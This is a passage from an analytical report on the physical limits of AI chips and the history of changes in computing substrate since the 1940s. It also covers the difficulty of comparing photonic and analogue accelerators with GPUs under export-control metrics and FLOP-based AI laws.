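No conventional circuit could get near that ceiling. By Ho and colleagues' scaling, an 8-bit multiplier switches at least 120 transistors per operation rather than 10, and each switching event needs 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy to be reliable. These two corrections remove 2 to 3 of the 6.6 orders of magnitude. A better switch that still erases bits could therefore beat the central CMOS estimate by a factor of perhaps 20 to 200. Going further would require reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits.

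Ho and colleagues define CMOS narrowly, so their limit does not apply to analogue or optical computing, to carbon nanotubes, or to designs that compute inside the memory, even if those are made of silicon.

### The forecast of a plateau by 2035

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022), by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, reached an earlier date by studying the chips themselves. They fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained 95% of the variation in speed.

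In this projection, transistors keep shrinking on trend until they reach a physical limit, most likely between 0.7 and 3 nanometres, with a median date of 2030. Designers can then add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, an option that runs out around 2033. Performance stops growing at some point between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. These are 32-bit operations on a GPU's general-purpose cores and exclude the matrix units that do most AI work.

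Rubin performs 1.3 × 10^14 such operations a second, and HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* confirms that this figure is for the general-purpose cores. That is near the bottom of the predicted band, and nothing so far contradicts the predicted speeds. If speed doubled every 2.7 years from there, as it did for the top GPUs in the data, it would reach 10^15 in about 2034.

The assumptions behind these predictions have held up less well. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu measured transistor size by the name of the manufacturing process, and Rubin's "3 nanometre" process is already at the edge of the physical limit in their model. But transistors in such a process are about 48 nanometres apart, so the name is a poor guide to how much further they can shrink. Cores are not getting simpler either, although the model assumes that the number of transistors per core will fall. Rubin has 336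 billion transistors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026). Its speed and clock rate imply about 27,000 general-purpose cores, or about 12 million transistors per core, compared with 2.6 to 12 million for the AI chips in the data in 2022.

Nvidia has used much of the extra silicon for matrix units instead. Rubin does 16-bit operations 30 times as fast as 32-bit ones, and 4-bit operations 270 times as fast. AI developers would hardly be affected if 32-bit speed stopped growing, so the 2022 forecast is a poor guide to when AI chips will stop improving, even if its dates are right for 32-bit speed.

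### Which gains can continue

Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast at 4-bit arithmetic as the GB200, the chip it succeeds. SemiAnalysis traces the gain to 1.4 times as many processing blocks, matrix units twice as wide and a 25% faster clock. Multiplied together, these account for the full gain. At 16 bits, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, so about half of the 4-bit improvement came from designing the chip for low precision.

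Lowering numerical precision can bring little further improvement, since even if 2-bit arithmetic proved usable, only one or two more halvings of bit width would remain. Specialisation is limited too, because designers can remove the tenfold overhead around the multipliers only once. A faster clock raises speed but uses more power.

Smaller transistors can keep improving chips for several more generations, but slowly. Rubin has 4.2 times as many transistors as the H100 on about 2.4 times the area, so density rose by a factor of 1.75 in four years. Greater density also doesn't necessarily make chips cheaper. According to Asterisk's 2023 essay *How Hardware Affects AI Progress*, the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011.

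Packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and stacks of memory into one unit, has more room to grow. Rubin combines two large processor dies with eight memory stacks and reads 19.2 trillion bytes a second, 5.7 times the H100's rate. Asterisk's essay extrapolated the slow historical growth of memory bandwidth and warned that this might limit computing to a threefold increase by 2030. Nvidia passed the bandwidth projected for 2030 four years early, and it plans a package with four processor dies for 2027. But twice the silicon costs roughly twice as much and draws roughly twice the power, so packaging improves the speed of a single unit much more than it improves operations per dollar or per joule.

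Manufacturers can also stack layers of transistors. Asterisk's essay suggests that stacking and packaging could increase density at least tenfold by 2030, and more layers could follow. Stacking saves energy by shortening some wires, but every layer adds heat that has to escape through the same surface. Heat may already prevent memory stacks of more than 12 layers, according to the essay, and processors run hotter than memory. At today's energy per operation, a chip with ten active layers would have to shed ten times as much heat as a chip with one, so the number of useful layers also depends on how far engineers can lower the voltage.

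## How often computing has changed its physical basis, and how long it took

Computer makers have replaced the devices inside their machines several times since the 1940s. Engineers have also proposed many replacements that failed, and an estimate of how often such changes happen has to count those too. Each change below has three dates: the first working device, the first commercial machine built on it, and the year when most new machines used it. The last date is a judgement and could be wrong by two or three years.

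### The changes that happened

The computers of around 1940 used relays, switches in which an electromagnet pulls a metal contact shut. A relay takes several thousandths of a second to switch. A vacuum tube, which controls a stream of electrons and has no moving parts, is roughly a thousand times as fast. In 1918 two British physicists, William Eccles and Frank Jordan, connected two tubes so that they could hold one bit, but nobody made computers from tubes until the 1940s. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) covers 253 computing devices, including relay machines from 1939 to 1944 and tube machines from 1942 to 1961. Wartime demand for speed drove the change, but relays were more reliable, and Harvard finished another large relay computer in 1947, after the tube-based ENIAC was running. Companies began selling tube computers in 1951, and by about 1953 hardly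 anyone was designing new relay computers.

Early computers used vacuum tubes, which ran hot and burned out. ENIAC had about 18,000 of them and drew about 150 kilowatts. Bell Labs made the first transistor in 1947, and IBM shipped a transistor calculator ten years later. Meanwhile, tube makers had developed longer-lasting tubes for computers, and IBM still released a large tube machine, the 709, in 1958. Its transistor version followed in 1959 and ran about six times as fast. By about 1961, new designs used transistors. Most early transistors were made of germanium, but silicon replaced it as the main material between 1960 and 1962.

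Workers still had to package, test and solder each transistor separately, so wiring became the main cost and a common source of faults. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments put several components on one piece of semiconductor in 1958. Missile programmes bought many of the first integrated circuits, and commercial computers used them from about 1965. IBM was more cautious and built its System/360 of 1964 with tiny separate transistors mounted on ceramic modules. Integrated circuits were standard by about 1970. They changed how manufacturers made and joined transistors but not how a transistor works, so they do not count as a new substrate here.

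Mainframes, the large computers used by banks and governments, had bipolar transistors. Fast bipolar circuits draw current all the time, while CMOS circuits draw it mostly when they switch. Frank Wanlass of Fairchild devised CMOS in 1963. It was slow at first, and manufacturers used it in watches and calculators, and later in microprocessors. Mainframe makers kept bipolar chips for their speed and cooled them with water. IBM's first CMOS mainframes, in 1994, were slower than its bipolar ones but much cheaper to build and cool, and by about 1998 they were also faster. According to the historian of technology Mody (2016), the move away from bipolar chips helped save IBM from bankruptcy.

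Memory changed separately. From the 1950s, computers stored each bit in a small magnetic ring, called a core, threaded on wires, often by hand. Memory chips appeared around 1965, and in 1971 IBM delivered a mainframe whose main memory was made entirely of chips. Core manufacturers had cut their price from about a dollar a bit to about a cent, but the price of chips fell faster, and chips had taken over by about 1975. The arithmetic circuits stayed the same, so this change does not count as a new substrate either.

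### The challengers that failed

Superconducting computers failed twice. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when very cold, and in the late 1950s several American companies worked on the cryotron, a switch in which the current in one superconducting wire destroys the superconductivity of another. Mody reports that by 1961 General Electric had a cryotron memory circuit at least as sophisticated as some silicon circuits. The company gave up on cryotrons within about a year, because silicon chips worked at room temperature and suited mass production. IBM, which had put 100 people on cryotrons, ended its work in 1965.

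Juri Matisoo, an IBM physicist, then used the leftover equipment to make Josephson junctions. Each consists of two superconductors separated by an insulating layer thin enough for pairs of electrons to tunnel through. It can switch in less than a billionth of a second while using very little power. By 1967 Matisoo had a circuit that stored a bit. The programme grew to about 125 people and $20 million a year, a quarter of it from the National Security Agency, which wanted faster codebreaking. Robert Keyes, an IBM physicist known for his scepticism about rivals to the transistor, wrote in 1975 that Josephson devices seemed "the most likely candidate" for a much faster computer.

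In 1980 an IBM review estimated that a Josephson chip might eventually be three to six times as fast as a bipolar silicon chip that gave off the same heat. Even if silicon chips got only 1.24 times faster each year, the rate at which computing costs were then falling, they would close a threefold gap in five years and a sixfold gap in eight. Josephson circuits also had to reset after every clock cycle, and occasionally one failed to. Twelve of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the programme, but a new director won it two more years. A second review found that fixing the reset problem would slow the chips down and that the memory cells would be hard to shrink. IBM cancelled the programme in September 1983, eleven months after *National Geographic* reported that a supercomputer ten times as fast as existing ones was coming.

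A Japanese government programme continued until 1989. Tech Monitor reported that one of the programme's laboratories claimed a complete four-chip computer that carried out a billion instructions a second, but the programme still ended with the conclusion that silicon had improved too fast to catch. IBM's decision to cancel was sound, but its reviews had compared Josephson chips with bipolar silicon. The 1980 study looked 15 years ahead, and IBM was replacing bipolar silicon before that period ended.

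Gallium arsenide, a semiconductor, came closer to success. Hewlett-Packard had working logic circuits made from it in 1974. Electrons move through it several times as fast as through silicon in a weak electric field, but this advantage shrinks in very small transistors, where the fields are strong. It also lacks a good natural insulating oxide and is poorly suited to the paired transistors that make CMOS efficient. Its wafers were small and brittle, so chips cost more. Convex sold supercomputers with gallium arsenide chips in the early 1990s, and Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer of the time, used such chips in his Cray-3. His company installed one Cray-3 at an American research centre in 1993 but never sold any, and it went bankrupt in 1995. By then customers could get similar performance from many cheap CMOS microprocessors working together.

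Magnetic bubble memory stored bits as tiny magnetised spots, called bubbles, that a rotating magnetic field pushed around a thin film. It kept its contents without power and had no moving parts. Bell Labs developed it in the late 1960s, Texas Instruments sold it from 1977, and Intel had a one-megabit version by 1979. It was slower than memory chips because a computer had to wait for the right bubble to come round. Hard disks also involved a wait, but they stored data more cheaply. As chips and disks improved, bubble memory lost its market to them, and most manufacturers stopped making it in the early 1980s.

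In the optical computers of the 1980s, one beam of light changed how much of another beam a material let through. Bell Labs showed a small processor of this kind in 1990. The switches could not be much smaller than the wavelength of the light, about a micrometre. Transistors were already that small and still shrinking. Combining thousands of optical switches reliably was also difficult.

*Component variability as a limit in digital electronics*, a paper listed by IBM, also names tunnel diodes and resonant tunnelling devices as expensive failures. They failed partly because of how they pass on a signal. Relays, tubes and transistors have three terminals, and a weak signal at one controls a stronger current between the other two, so each stage restores the signal for the next. A tunnel diode or a simple Josephson junction has two terminals and switches when the combined input crosses a threshold.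 Small differences in manufacture move that threshold, and in a circuit with thousands of devices some will switch at the wrong time. Restoring the signal did not guarantee success, since gallium arsenide transistors also had three terminals and still lost out.

Customers in other markets also let manufacturers learn to make new components before they were good enough for large computers. Transistors went into hearing aids and radios, integrated circuits into missiles, and CMOS into watches. The Josephson project, by contrast, had almost nothing to sell without a complete working computer.

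### A rough rate of change

| Technology | Working device | Commercial machine | Dominant | Years from device to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes | 1918 | 1951 | About 1953 | 35 |
| Transistors | 1947 | 1957 | About 1961 | 14 |
| Integrated circuits (same substrate) | 1958 | About 1965 | About 1970 | 12 |
| CMOS in mainframes | 1963 | 1994 | About 1998 | 35 |
| Semiconductor memory (not arithmetic) | About 1965 | 1971 | About 1975 | 10 |
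| Cryotrons | 1950s | None | Never | – |
| Tunnel diodes | 1957 | None | Never | – |
| Josephson junctions | 1966 | None | Never | – |
| Magnetic bubbles (not arithmetic) | Late 1960s | 1977 | Never | – |
| Gallium arsenide | 1974 | Early 1990s | Never | – |
| Resonant tunnelling devices | 1974 | None | Never | – |
| Optical logic | 1980s | None | Never | – |

Most of the delay came before the first commercial machine, which took 6 to 33 years to arrive. Dominance took another 2 to 5 years. The long lags depend on the starting date chosen. Counting from 1942, the date of the first tube computer in Nordhaus's data, cuts the lag for tubes from 35 years to 11. The short lags cover only technologies that became dominant, and exclude others, such as gallium arsenide and bubble memory, that reached the market but never did.

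By the test used here, the substrate for arithmetic has changed three times since 1939, to tubes, to transistors and to CMOS, or about once every 29 years. (Counting the move from germanium to silicon would make it four.) If changes arrived at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in the nine years to the end of 2035 would be 1 − e^(−9/29), or about 27%. There has been only one change in the 65 years since transistors took over in about 1961, and that rate gives 13%. That change was from one kind of silicon transistor to another, and no other material has displaced silicon since it became dominant in about 1962. If those 64 years with no change of material are counted as half an event, a common statistical convention, the chance of one by the end of 2035 is about 7%.

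These are chances of dominance, which is a higher bar than providing a tenth of new computing capacity, and they don't indicate which technology would win. Six technologies in the table were meant to replace transistors in logic circuits, or silicon as the material for them, and all six failed. Six cases are too few to show much, because even if each had a 39% chance of success, all six would fail about one time in twenty. Two of the six were superconducting, so the cases were not fully independent.

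Incomplete records have the opposite effect. A complete list would contain more failures, so the success rate per challenger would be lower. IBM's Josephson project left patents, press coverage and a historian's account. AT&T and Sperry each had a Josephson project about a tenth the size that left fewer records, and smaller projects elsewhere left fewer still.

Conditions have also changed since the 1950s, when a company could switch technology by redesigning a few products that sold in the hundreds or thousands. A new technology today must match an industry that ships millions of accelerators a year, so the last step should take longer than two to five years. But the failures since 1960 happened while silicon had enormous room to improve, and it now has less. The record is therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a period when silicon has nearly stopped improving.

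However, computing can change its physical basis without progress slowing first. Computing costs fell quickly in the decade after 1945, when vacuum tubes were the leading technology, but transistors still replaced them.

### Does one technology take over smoothly from the last?

Some forecasters think the underlying technology hardly matters, because computing power per dollar keeps growing whichever one is in use. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and divided the twentieth century into five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, whenever one paradigm "runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.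 He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest and another technology to take over "without missing a beat" (quoted in The New York Review of Books).

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, drew a similar curve through 150 machines. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips measured about three micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that progress was about to end. It sped up instead, which Moravec attributed to the industry's investment in solutions that had been unused in research laboratories. He thought the same would happen again and that successors to the transistor were "waiting on lab benches".

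In his example, researchers kept improving silicon by using shorter-wavelength light, lower voltages and better insulators. This supports a forecast of continued growth, but not a forecast that another technology will replace silicon. None of the successors he named in 1998 (single-electron transistors, quantum dots and single-molecule switches) has displaced silicon in commercial computers.

Nordhaus's data allow a better test because he estimated a separate rate of progress for each decade. The table converts his rates into yearly growth in computing per dollar, adjusted for inflation.

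| Period | Growth per year | New technology at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 1.01-fold | Electromechanical machines, then relays |
| 1945–55 | 1.57-fold | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 1.53-fold | Transistors |
| 1965–75 | 1.44-fold | Integrated circuits |
| 1975–85 | 1.24-fold | Semiconductor memory |
| 1985–95 | 2.10-fold | Microprocessors in mass-market computers |
| 1995–2006 | 1.84-fold | CMOS in mainframes |

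Only the accelerations of 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear. The 1945 acceleration fits the idea that a new substrate can transform the trend. The 1985 acceleration came without a new material, though microprocessor makers were adopting CMOS around then. Moravec gives an economic explanation for the 1980s, in which small computers reached ordinary consumers, competition increased, and software automated much of chip design. The time needed to bring out a new generation of computers fell from two years to less than nine months.

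The switch to transistors, the clearest change of substrate after the war, had no visible effect on the growth rate. This favours a weak version of the smooth-succession claim, that growth continued through the change, over Kurzweil's version, in which each new technology speeds growth up. But the evidence is imprecise. The standard error on the change in growth rate in 1955 is about 11 percentage points, which could hide a sizeable speed-up or slowdown. Rates fitted to whole decades also cannot show a pause of two or three years, and such a pause would matter a lot to someone forecasting 2035.

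The early data fit the claim worst. Moravec estimates that by 1940 machines calculated a thousand times faster than people did by hand. Nordhaus finds that the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as a clerk, and that the cost per calculation barely changed before 1945. In his early data, estimates for the same machine differ by up to a factor of three, which is too little to explain the disagreement. Kurzweil's three-year doubling time covers the period up to 1950, so it averages the slow decades with the first years of electronic computers.

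The absolute values in these series also need checking before reuse. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* found that a chart axis in Nordhaus's 2001 draft seems to be off by about seven orders of magnitude. The published paper lists the typical cost for the 1950s as $76 per unit, but its growth rates imply 76 cents. Neither error changes the yearly rates above.

A deeper objection is that Kurzweil chose both the machines and the paradigms after the fact. His 49 machines are "famous" ones, and a computer often becomes famous because it was unusually good for its time. His curve therefore leaves out failures such as the cryotron and the Cray-3, which makes the succession look more orderly than it did to people choosing between technologies. The boundaries between paradigms are also doubtful, and drawing them differently could divide the same history into three paradigms or seven. Relay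 computers span only five years in Nordhaus's data and overlap with tube machines. Kurzweil counts integrated circuits as a paradigm but not the move from bipolar chips to CMOS, which did change the device.

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, Tuomi criticizes later writers for stretching Moore's Law to cover processor speed, economics and social change, often well beyond Gordon Moore's assumptions. Moore's original observation concerned the cheapest way to manufacture chips.

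Most of the growth in computing per dollar also came without a change in physical basis. At Nordhaus's rates, computing per dollar rose about 240,000-fold from 1945 to 1975, as the industry moved from tubes to transistors and then integrated circuits. From 1975 to 2006 it rose about 12 million-fold, almost entirely on silicon microprocessors. Progress later slowed, and no new substrate arrived to restore it. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computing has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even after allowing for new types of chip and cloud computing.

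### The move from CPUs to GPUs

The hardware change that mattered most to AI was the switch from CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, to GPUs. It is not in the table of substrates because both kinds of processor were digital CMOS and only the architecture changed. Researchers trained most neural networks on CPUs until about 2012. That year AlexNet, a network trained on two gaming GPUs, won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the field switched. *Transformative AI and Compute* dates the modern era of AI computing from this point and credits GPUs with a new, faster trend in training compute.

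The change was also quick. Nvidia released CUDA, its tool for programming GPUs to do general calculations, in 2007, five years before AlexNet. Chipmakers did not need a new manufacturing process, and sales to gamers had already funded much of the development. Even so, not all experts foresaw the extent of the change. Two years after AlexNet, Markov listed general-purpose GPUs among emerging computers that beat CPUs "in some cases".

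He also gave examples of how much specialisation can achieve without a new substrate: dedicated chips made biomolecular simulations 100 times as fast and video decoding 500 times as efficient. Bitcoin mining also moved to dedicated chips, because it repeats one fixed calculation. AI models vary more, which limits how far designers can specialise chips for them. Still, these gains are as large as many that developers promise from new physics, so a big improvement alone does not show that the substrate has changed.

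Cheaper hardware does not automatically reach AI researchers either. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls a chart he made in 1974 showing that the price of a transistor fell from $100 in 1950 to $1 in 1960 and one cent in 1970. He says the computers available to AI researchers had meanwhile stayed at about a million instructions a second for 20 years, and they stayed there for another 15.

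## How to compare hardware that computes in different ways

Developers of photonic and analogue chips often claim that a device is, say, 100 times more efficient than a GPU. They calculate this by dividing the device's operations per joule by the GPU's. The ratio is useful only if an operation is the same amount of work on both machines and the energy figures cover the same equipment, and published comparisons often meet neither condition.

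### What counts as one operation

A 4-bit and a 16-bit multiplication each count as one operation, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 16-bit number 65,536, so a 4-bit chip has to round a model's weights much more coarsely. Its multipliers also use only about a sixteenth of the energy, by the scaling rule of Ho and colleagues. The 4-bit chip's higher operation count is a fair comparison if the model works just as well at 4 bits, but someone has to run the model to find out.

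Vendors also count work that their chips skip. Nvidia's matrix units can skip weights that are zero, if the zeros follow a set pattern, and the advertised speed includes the skipped multiplications. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026), a review of computing with light and other waves, therefore halves the H100's advertised speed, from 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second to 989.5 trillion.

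An analogue array gives a slightly different answer each time it repeats a calculation. If the correct sum is 8, it might return 7.9 on one run and 8.2 on the next. Engineers express this noise as an effective number of bits, the precision of an ideal digital device with the same average error. Hadia and colleagues list 7.61 effective bits for PACE, an optical accelerator, so it can distinguish about 200 levels. They warn that this precision is not equivalent to 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. Analogue levels are evenly spaced across one fixed range, whereas a common 8-bit floating-point format covers magnitudes from about 0.002 to 448, with finer steps for smaller numbers.

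Comparing raw operation counts can be misleading. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) points out that an analogue chip can have a much higher multiply-accumulate rate than a digital chip and still classify images less accurately. The roadmap calls for an "effective" multiply-accumulate that accounts for precision or accuracy, but there is no agreed definition. *Performance Tradeoffs of General-Purpose Digital Hardware and Application-Specific Analog Hardware* (Natalino, Li and colleagues, 2024) charts GPUs, analogue electronics and photonic chips by operations per second per watt. Some of the new devices appear 100 to 1,000 times as efficient as GPUs, but the paper acknowledges that several of those figures are projections or come from small or partial implementations, and that photonic hardware generally reaches only 7 to 8 bits of precision.

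Operations are also hard to count in optical devices, because light passing through a lens does not perform separate multiplications. Researchers instead report how many operations a digital computer would need to get the same result, which depends on the algorithm it uses. For example, a lens can perform a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns. For an image of a million pixels, the direct calculation takes about 10^12 multiply-accumulates, while the standard fast algorithm takes a few tens of millions. Using the direct count instead of the fast one can make the lens look tens of thousands of times more productive.

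Operation counts can mislead even on ordinary digital hardware. *FLOPs vs Real Work* (2026) cites an experiment with image classifiers in which energy use tracked the number of operations among models of the same design, but hardly at all across different designs.

### Total Processing Performance

American export controls measure every chip with a single number, Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. At 8 bits it performs twice as many operations a second, so its TPP stays the same.

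A chip's TPP can vary with the bit width used to calculate it, in which case the rules take the highest value. Nvidia's Rubin scores 64,000 by its 16-bit rate but about 140,000 by its 8-bit or 4-bit rate. TPP counts only dense arithmetic, so skipping zeros doesn't raise the score.

*Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) reports that the American government began in 1991 with a formula that scaled operations non-linearly by bit length, switched in 2006 to one that emphasised 64-bit arithmetic, and returned to bit length in 2022. The 2022 version used the bit length of the input or output numbers, whichever was longer, but a revision soon limited it to the inputs.

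Rules issued in October 2023 required a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department eased its policy and began reviewing applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Federal Register, 2026). DRAM is memory in separate chips beside the processor. The department still presumes denial for most other applications (Covington, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* calculates that AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies for case-by-case review, with a TPP of 20,800.

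TPP doesn't measure memory, which the bandwidth limit partly makes up for. An H100 and an H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it about 1.4 times as fast. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that exporting the permitted maximum of 890,000 H200s would add over 250% to China's projected processing power for 2026, and even more to its inference capacity once memory is taken into account.

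But a limit on DRAM bandwidth assumes that a chip keeps its weights in DRAM. Groq's chip keeps them in on-chip memory, so its DRAM bandwidth is zero. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a test of eight accelerators, reports that the chip performs 188 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of about 3,000 at that precision. The chip is well below both limits, despite its very fast memory.

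### Counting memory and communication

In November 2026, Epoch AI published Jason Li's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. Combining the index with chip sales from Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives the 4.6-fold yearly growth in agentic inference capacity mentioned earlier, while capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. By these figures, each unit of 8-bit capacity could do about 1.8 times as much agentic inference as a year earlier.

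In agentic inference, a model works through a task in many steps, often calling other programs. Most of what it reads at each step is text it has already read. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX InferenceXv3* explains that the system therefore saves intermediate results for reuse, which takes a lot of memory and requires moving data between chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) adds that a chip can run out of memory while its arithmetic units and memory connection are both underused. Comparing chips only by operations and bandwidth would not show that memory capacity is the limit.

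The index is suitable for forecasting how many AI agents the world can run, but less suitable for forecasting training, which depends more on arithmetic. It also reflects how agents work now, and a forecast for 2035 has to allow for different software. A new device that only multiplies faster would gain less on the index than on a count of operations, while a better memory would gain more.

### Measuring work as information

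Hawkins and Vuduc, both at the Georgia Institute of Technology, propose giving up operations as the unit. They treat a computation like a telephone line, with inputs at one end and outputs at the other, and measure how much the output reveals about the input. Claude Shannon's information theory calls this mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the input, in bits, before anyone sees the output, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The capacity of the operation is the largest value of H(X) − H(X|Y) over all possible probability distributions of the input. Multiplying the capacity by the number of operations per second gives a speed in bits per second.

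As a rough rule, the capacity is the smaller of the total input bits and the total output bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a capacity of at most 16 bits. Checking whether one number is larger than another has a capacity of at most one bit, because the answer is yes or no. Noise lowers the capacity. If each output bit has a 5% chance of flipping, about 71% of the information gets through. A weight known in advance to be zero adds no capacity, so vendors could not claim credit for skipping it.

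This measure makes comparisons between number formats much less arbitrary, and for digital chips the result is close to TPP. But it has serious problems when comparing a GPU with an analogue array. Hawkins and Vuduc count communication as a computation that leaves its data unchanged, so a wire that copies 64 bits scores as much as a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers. The measure also ignores which bits are wrong, although an error in the first digit of a weight does far more damage than an error in the last.

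The result also depends on what counts as one operation. An array of 256 by 256 weights with 8-bit inputs and outputs, counted as a single operation, can deliver at most 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits per step. A digital chip that does the same job with 65,536 separate multiply-accumulates scores 256 times as much for the same answer if each one is credited with 8 bits. Hawkins and Vuduc develop their method only for deterministic digital machines and leave the extensions to future work. *Information Processing Capacity of Stationary Physical Systems* (2026) develops a related measure of the total information that a user can get out of a physical device. Neither measures how well a device would run a particular language model.

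### What a law that counts FLOP would miss

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets the threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 operations, is above both thresholds. Neither law adjusts for precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one.

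A photonic processor that multiplies by making beams of light interfere performs neither integer nor floating-point operations. If these laws are read literally, only the arithmetic done by the digital electronics around it would count. A developer could then train a very large model on photonic hardware and report a small number of operations.

Regulators could instead calculate the number of operations from the model. The usual estimate, six operations per weight per token, is the same on any hardware, but it works only for models with an ordinary table of weights. Some researchers train a physical device by adjusting it until it responds correctly, and the nearest digital equivalent may be a simulation of the device. The count would then depend on the simulation's level of detail, just as the count for a lens depends on the digital method. A law could resolve this by specifying the method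 of calculation.

The performance measure used in export limits can also overstate what a chip can do. ACCEL, a chip that combines light with analogue electronics to classify images, has a reported speed of 4,550 trillion equivalent operations a second. If regulators treated these as 8-bit operations, the chip's TPP would be 36,400, more than twice that of an H200. Hadia and colleagues note that the speed is for sorting images into three classes and does not measure general matrix multiplication.

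### The energy a new device does not save

Even with a fair unit of work, a claim may cover only part of the machine. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a program helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. The same holds for energy. If a new device makes a share f of the energy use s times as efficient, then:

overall gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

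If multiplication takes half of a machine's energy and a new multiplier is 100 times as efficient as the old one, the machine will use 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the energy it used before. That makes it about twice as efficient overall.

| Share of energy the device affects | Overall gain if that part becomes 100 times as efficient | Gain if that part needs no energy |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.7 | 1.7 |
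| 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 100 |

GPUs account for about 40% of the power in AI data centres, so the first row gives a rough limit on the gain from replacing only the GPUs. The actual gain would be somewhat larger, because chips that produce less heat also need less cooling.

The formula leaves out any energy that the new device adds. If the device affects 90% of the energy but needs lasers and converters that use 10% as much energy as the whole old machine, the gain falls from 9.2 to 1/(0.1 + 0.009 + 0.1), or 4.8. Making the multiplier more efficient would then barely increase the gain.

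Tests of digital chips also show smaller speed gains on a complete task than on a single operation. Golden and colleagues found that Groq's chip was 300 times as fast as an H100 at one minor operation (the reciprocal of a square root), 14 times as fast at matrix multiplication, and 3.3 times as fast per token when generating text with a small language model. For a 70-billion-weight model, which needs hundreds of Groq chips, they calculated that communication between the chips kept Groq from offering any of the best combinations of speed and energy use.

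Rated power is also a poor guide to energy use. Nvidia's GPUs drew 50% to 60% of their rated power while generating text, but Cerebras's wafer-sized chip drew all of it. When idle, the GPUs drew 20% of their rated power and the Cerebras machine 80%. Golden and colleagues calculated that the Cerebras machine has to be busy 34% of the time to match a cluster of 32 H100s in energy per token. A photonic machine whose lasers stay on between jobs would have the same problem.

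### Data converters

The numbers in a data centre are digital. Before an analogue or optical processor can use them, a digital-to-analogue converter has to turn each input into a voltage, a current or a brightness. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures each output and turns it back into bits.

The energy these conversions use rises steeply with precision. A typical analogue-to-digital converter stores the signal as a voltage on a small capacitor. Heat makes that voltage fluctuate by about √(kT/C), where C is the capacitance. Each extra bit of precision halves the voltage steps, so the fluctuation must also halve. That requires four times the capacitance, and about four times the energy to charge it. At low precision the fluctuation matters less and other circuits use most of the energy, so the total roughly doubles with each bit. An 8-bit conversion therefore uses somewhere between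 16 and 256 times as much energy as a 4-bit one.

Larger arrays can reduce the conversion energy per multiply-accumulate. An array with N inputs and N outputs performs N² multiply-accumulates but needs only 2N conversions, or 2/N conversions per multiply-accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that each conversion takes 1 picojoule. A single multiplier would then use 2 picojoules on conversions per multiply-accumulate, more than the 1.4 picojoules an H100 uses for the whole operation. A 16 by 16 array would use 0.125 picojoules, and a 256 by 256 array about 0.008.

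But a larger array also adds up more terms, so the sum covers a wider range. If N rises from 64 to 256, the largest possible sum is four times as large, and keeping the same step size takes two more bits. The output converter uses 4 to 16 times as much energy for four times as many multiply-accumulates, so at best the extra precision cancels the saving. Designers usually let the output converter round more coarsely instead, which works if the model stays accurate enough. Anyone who claims a benefit from a large array also needs to show that it does.

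Large tables of weights also have to be split across many arrays. A table of 8,000 by 8,000 weights needs about 1,000 arrays of 256 by 256. Each final output is then the sum of 32 partial results, and each of these must be converted to a digital value before digital circuits can add them.

A fast optical circuit can use more energy per operation than a GPU if it can't spread its energy overhead across multiple channels. Hadia and colleagues list a single-channel circuit that uses an estimated 9 picojoules per operation, including the energy for the laser and detector and assumed values for the converters and memory. An H100 at its rated power uses 0.7 picojoules per operation.

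### A checklist, applied to one chip

A reader can test most efficiency claims with six questions:

1. Did both machines do the same task with the same accuracy?
2. Did they use the same precision, and if not, did the test show that the difference was harmless?
3. Does the energy figure include memory, conversion, cooling and lasers?
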